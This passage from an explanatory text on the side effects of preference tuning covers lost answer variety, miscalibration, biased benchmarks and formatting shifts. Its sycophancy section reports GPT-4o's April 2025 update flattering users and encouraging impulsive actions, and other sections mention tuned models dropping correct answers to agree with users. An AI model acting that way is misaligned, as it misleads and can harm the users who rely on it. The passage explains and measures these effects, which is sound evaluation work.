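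Some of the lost variety doesn't matter, because a base model's answers differ partly because they contain different mistakes. When Karouzos and colleagues looked only at correct answers, 83% of the drop remained on a test of following instructions, but only 38% on a set of programming problems. The tuned models' stories also beat the base model's in over 97% of comparisons. The loss of variety matters most for tasks that call for a range of answers, such as brainstorming or questions on which people hold different values. On one set of prompts about contested topics, the Think model lost 78% of its variety.

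Restoring variety in a model's answers usually involves a tradeoff. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes earlier work that replaced the KL penalty in DPO and PPO with other measures of distance from the starting model. Answers became more varied but somewhat less aligned with human preferences.

### Sycophancy

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT‑4o that made ChatGPT flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing it on 28 April. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes this behaviour to several adjustments that had each looked beneficial alone, including the reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. Together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

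Suppose, as an invented example, that the main reward subtracts 0.3 for a flattering answer and user votes add 0.5. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, flattery loses 0.22 overall. Changing the weights to 0.6 and 0.4 gives it a net gain of 0.02, so training begins to favor it even though neither reward has changed. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and gives no measurements, so the relative importance of the adjustments is unknown.

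OpenAI's tests failed to catch the update's sycophancy. The automatic evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. User approval is a poor test for sycophancy in a model trained to win that approval, and a higher win rate has the same problem.

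A better measure is to ask factual questions twice, once neutrally and once with the user stating a wrong answer, and count how many correct answers become wrong. Some answers would change on any second attempt, so the neutral version also needs repeating. If 30 of 200 correct answers become wrong after the user's claim and 10 become wrong on a plain repeat, sycophancy explains about 20 of the changes, or 10% of the correct answers. The user's message should contain no argument or evidence, because changing an answer in response to good evidence isn't sycophancy.

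### Trustworthiness benchmarks

*More RLHF, More Trust?* (Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju, 2024) tested whether tuning on general human preferences makes models more trustworthy. The study used Llama 7B and three Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters. Each model was trained with SFT on the preferred answers in Anthropic's dialogue data, then with either PPO or DPO.

| Test | Average change from the base model | Main stage responsible |
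|---|---|---|
| Toxic text | No clear change | – |
| Agreement with stereotypes | From under 40% to over 80% | SFT |
| Immoral actions not recognized | From 56.8% to 38.3% (PPO) or 40.3% (DPO) | SFT, then PPO or DPO |
| Accuracy on questions that invite false answers | 25% lower | SFT |
| Revealing private information | 12% higher | PPO or DPO |

Training on human preferences therefore didn't reliably improve trustworthiness. But the paper's title overstates RLHF's role in the declines, since two of the three came mostly from SFT. The models are small and old by current standards, and Li and colleagues expect similar trends in larger ones but didn't test any.

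The stereotype and morality results may both come from a tendency to answer "yes." In one test, the model answered whether it agreed with 1,152 biased statements, and each "yes" counted as bias. In the other, it answered whether each of 983 immoral actions was against human morality, and each "no" counted as an error. A model that answered "yes" to a random 80% of all questions would look heavily biased on the first test and would miss only 20% of the immoral actions on the second. Li and colleagues suspect that tuning made the models more inclined to agree with users. A usable test needs matching items with the opposite right answer, such as harmless actions and true statements about the same groups.

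The privacy test has a similar ambiguity. The user gives the model some information, asks the model to keep it private, then asks for it back. More "leakage" may partly mean that the model obeys the latest request.

### Confidence

A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the answers to which it gives a 70% probability are right. The survey *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) notes that pretrained models are often well calibrated and that RLHF can destroy this calibration by shifting probability towards answers that were already likely. OpenAI reported a loss of calibration for GPT-4 in 2023.

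The formula for the optimal policy shows how RLHF could make a model overconfident. Suppose a model gives one answer a probability of 70% and the alternative 30%, and the reward model scores the likelier answer 0.1 higher. With $\beta = 0.05$, the likelier answer's probability rises to about 95%. If such answers are still right only 70% of the time, the model is now overconfident, even though its most likely answer hasn't changed.

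The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups questions by the model's confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\big|$$

where $n_b$ is the number of questions in group $b$ and $N$ is the total. Small groups inflate it. With 20 questions at 70% confidence, even a perfectly calibrated model shows an average gap of about eight points. A change in answer format can also cause a false alarm, for example if the tuned model begins with "The answer is" and the test reads the probability of the letter "A" as the first token.

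The probabilities a model assigns are also different from the certainty it expresses in its answers. A model can hedge every answer, as InstructGPT did when asked what happens if a cannonball is fired at a pumpkin, and users then can't tell which answers are doubtful. Comparing the accuracy of hedged and unhedged answers shows whether the hedging is informative. If both kinds are right equally often, the hedges only add length.

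### When one fix moves another effect

Correcting some biases can make others worse. Zhang and colleagues tested a reward model before and after other researchers had retrained it to remove several biases, none of them related to formatting. After the retraining, it chose bold text less often (77.5%, down from 95.5%) but lists more often (84.0%, up from 68.5%).

Changes in formatting can also distort measurements of length and language. Ten list items with bold openings add about 60 characters of markup, so length needs to be counted with and without markup. Lists can also hide language switches from the Language Confusion Benchmark, whose line check skips lines of four words or fewer. The check would flag a 60-word Spanish paragraph in an English answer but could miss the same words split into 15 four-word list items.

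Raising the temperature to make answers more varied also makes stray foreign words more likely, as it did in Command R. A length penalty may remove useful warnings along with the padding, just as it removed explanations from refusals. Developers therefore need to rerun all the checks after every fix, not just the one the fix was meant to improve.

The table includes length and language switching so that the list is complete. Unless otherwise noted, each comparison is between the checkpoints before and after a training stage, with the same prompts and settings.

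| Effect | Measure | Comparison | Common false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Median tokens, with and without markup | By kind of prompt | A changed system prompt or token limit |
| Language switching | Switches per 1,000 tokens | By language | Names, code, requested translations |
| Formatting | Share of answers with lists, headings or bold | On prompts that need prose | A system prompt that asks for formatting |
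| Stock phrases | Share of answers containing each phrase | By language, at equal length | Chance hits among thousands of phrases |
| Loss of variety | Distance in meaning between 16 answers | Correct answers only, where checkable | Fewer wrong or rambling answers |
| Sycophancy | Correct answers abandoned | Neutral prompt against one with a wrong claim | Ordinary variation between attempts |
| Stereotypes and morality | Error rate on yes-or-no questions | Matching items with the opposite right answer | A general habit of saying yes |
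| Miscalibration | Expected calibration error | Same questions and answer format | Too few questions per group |
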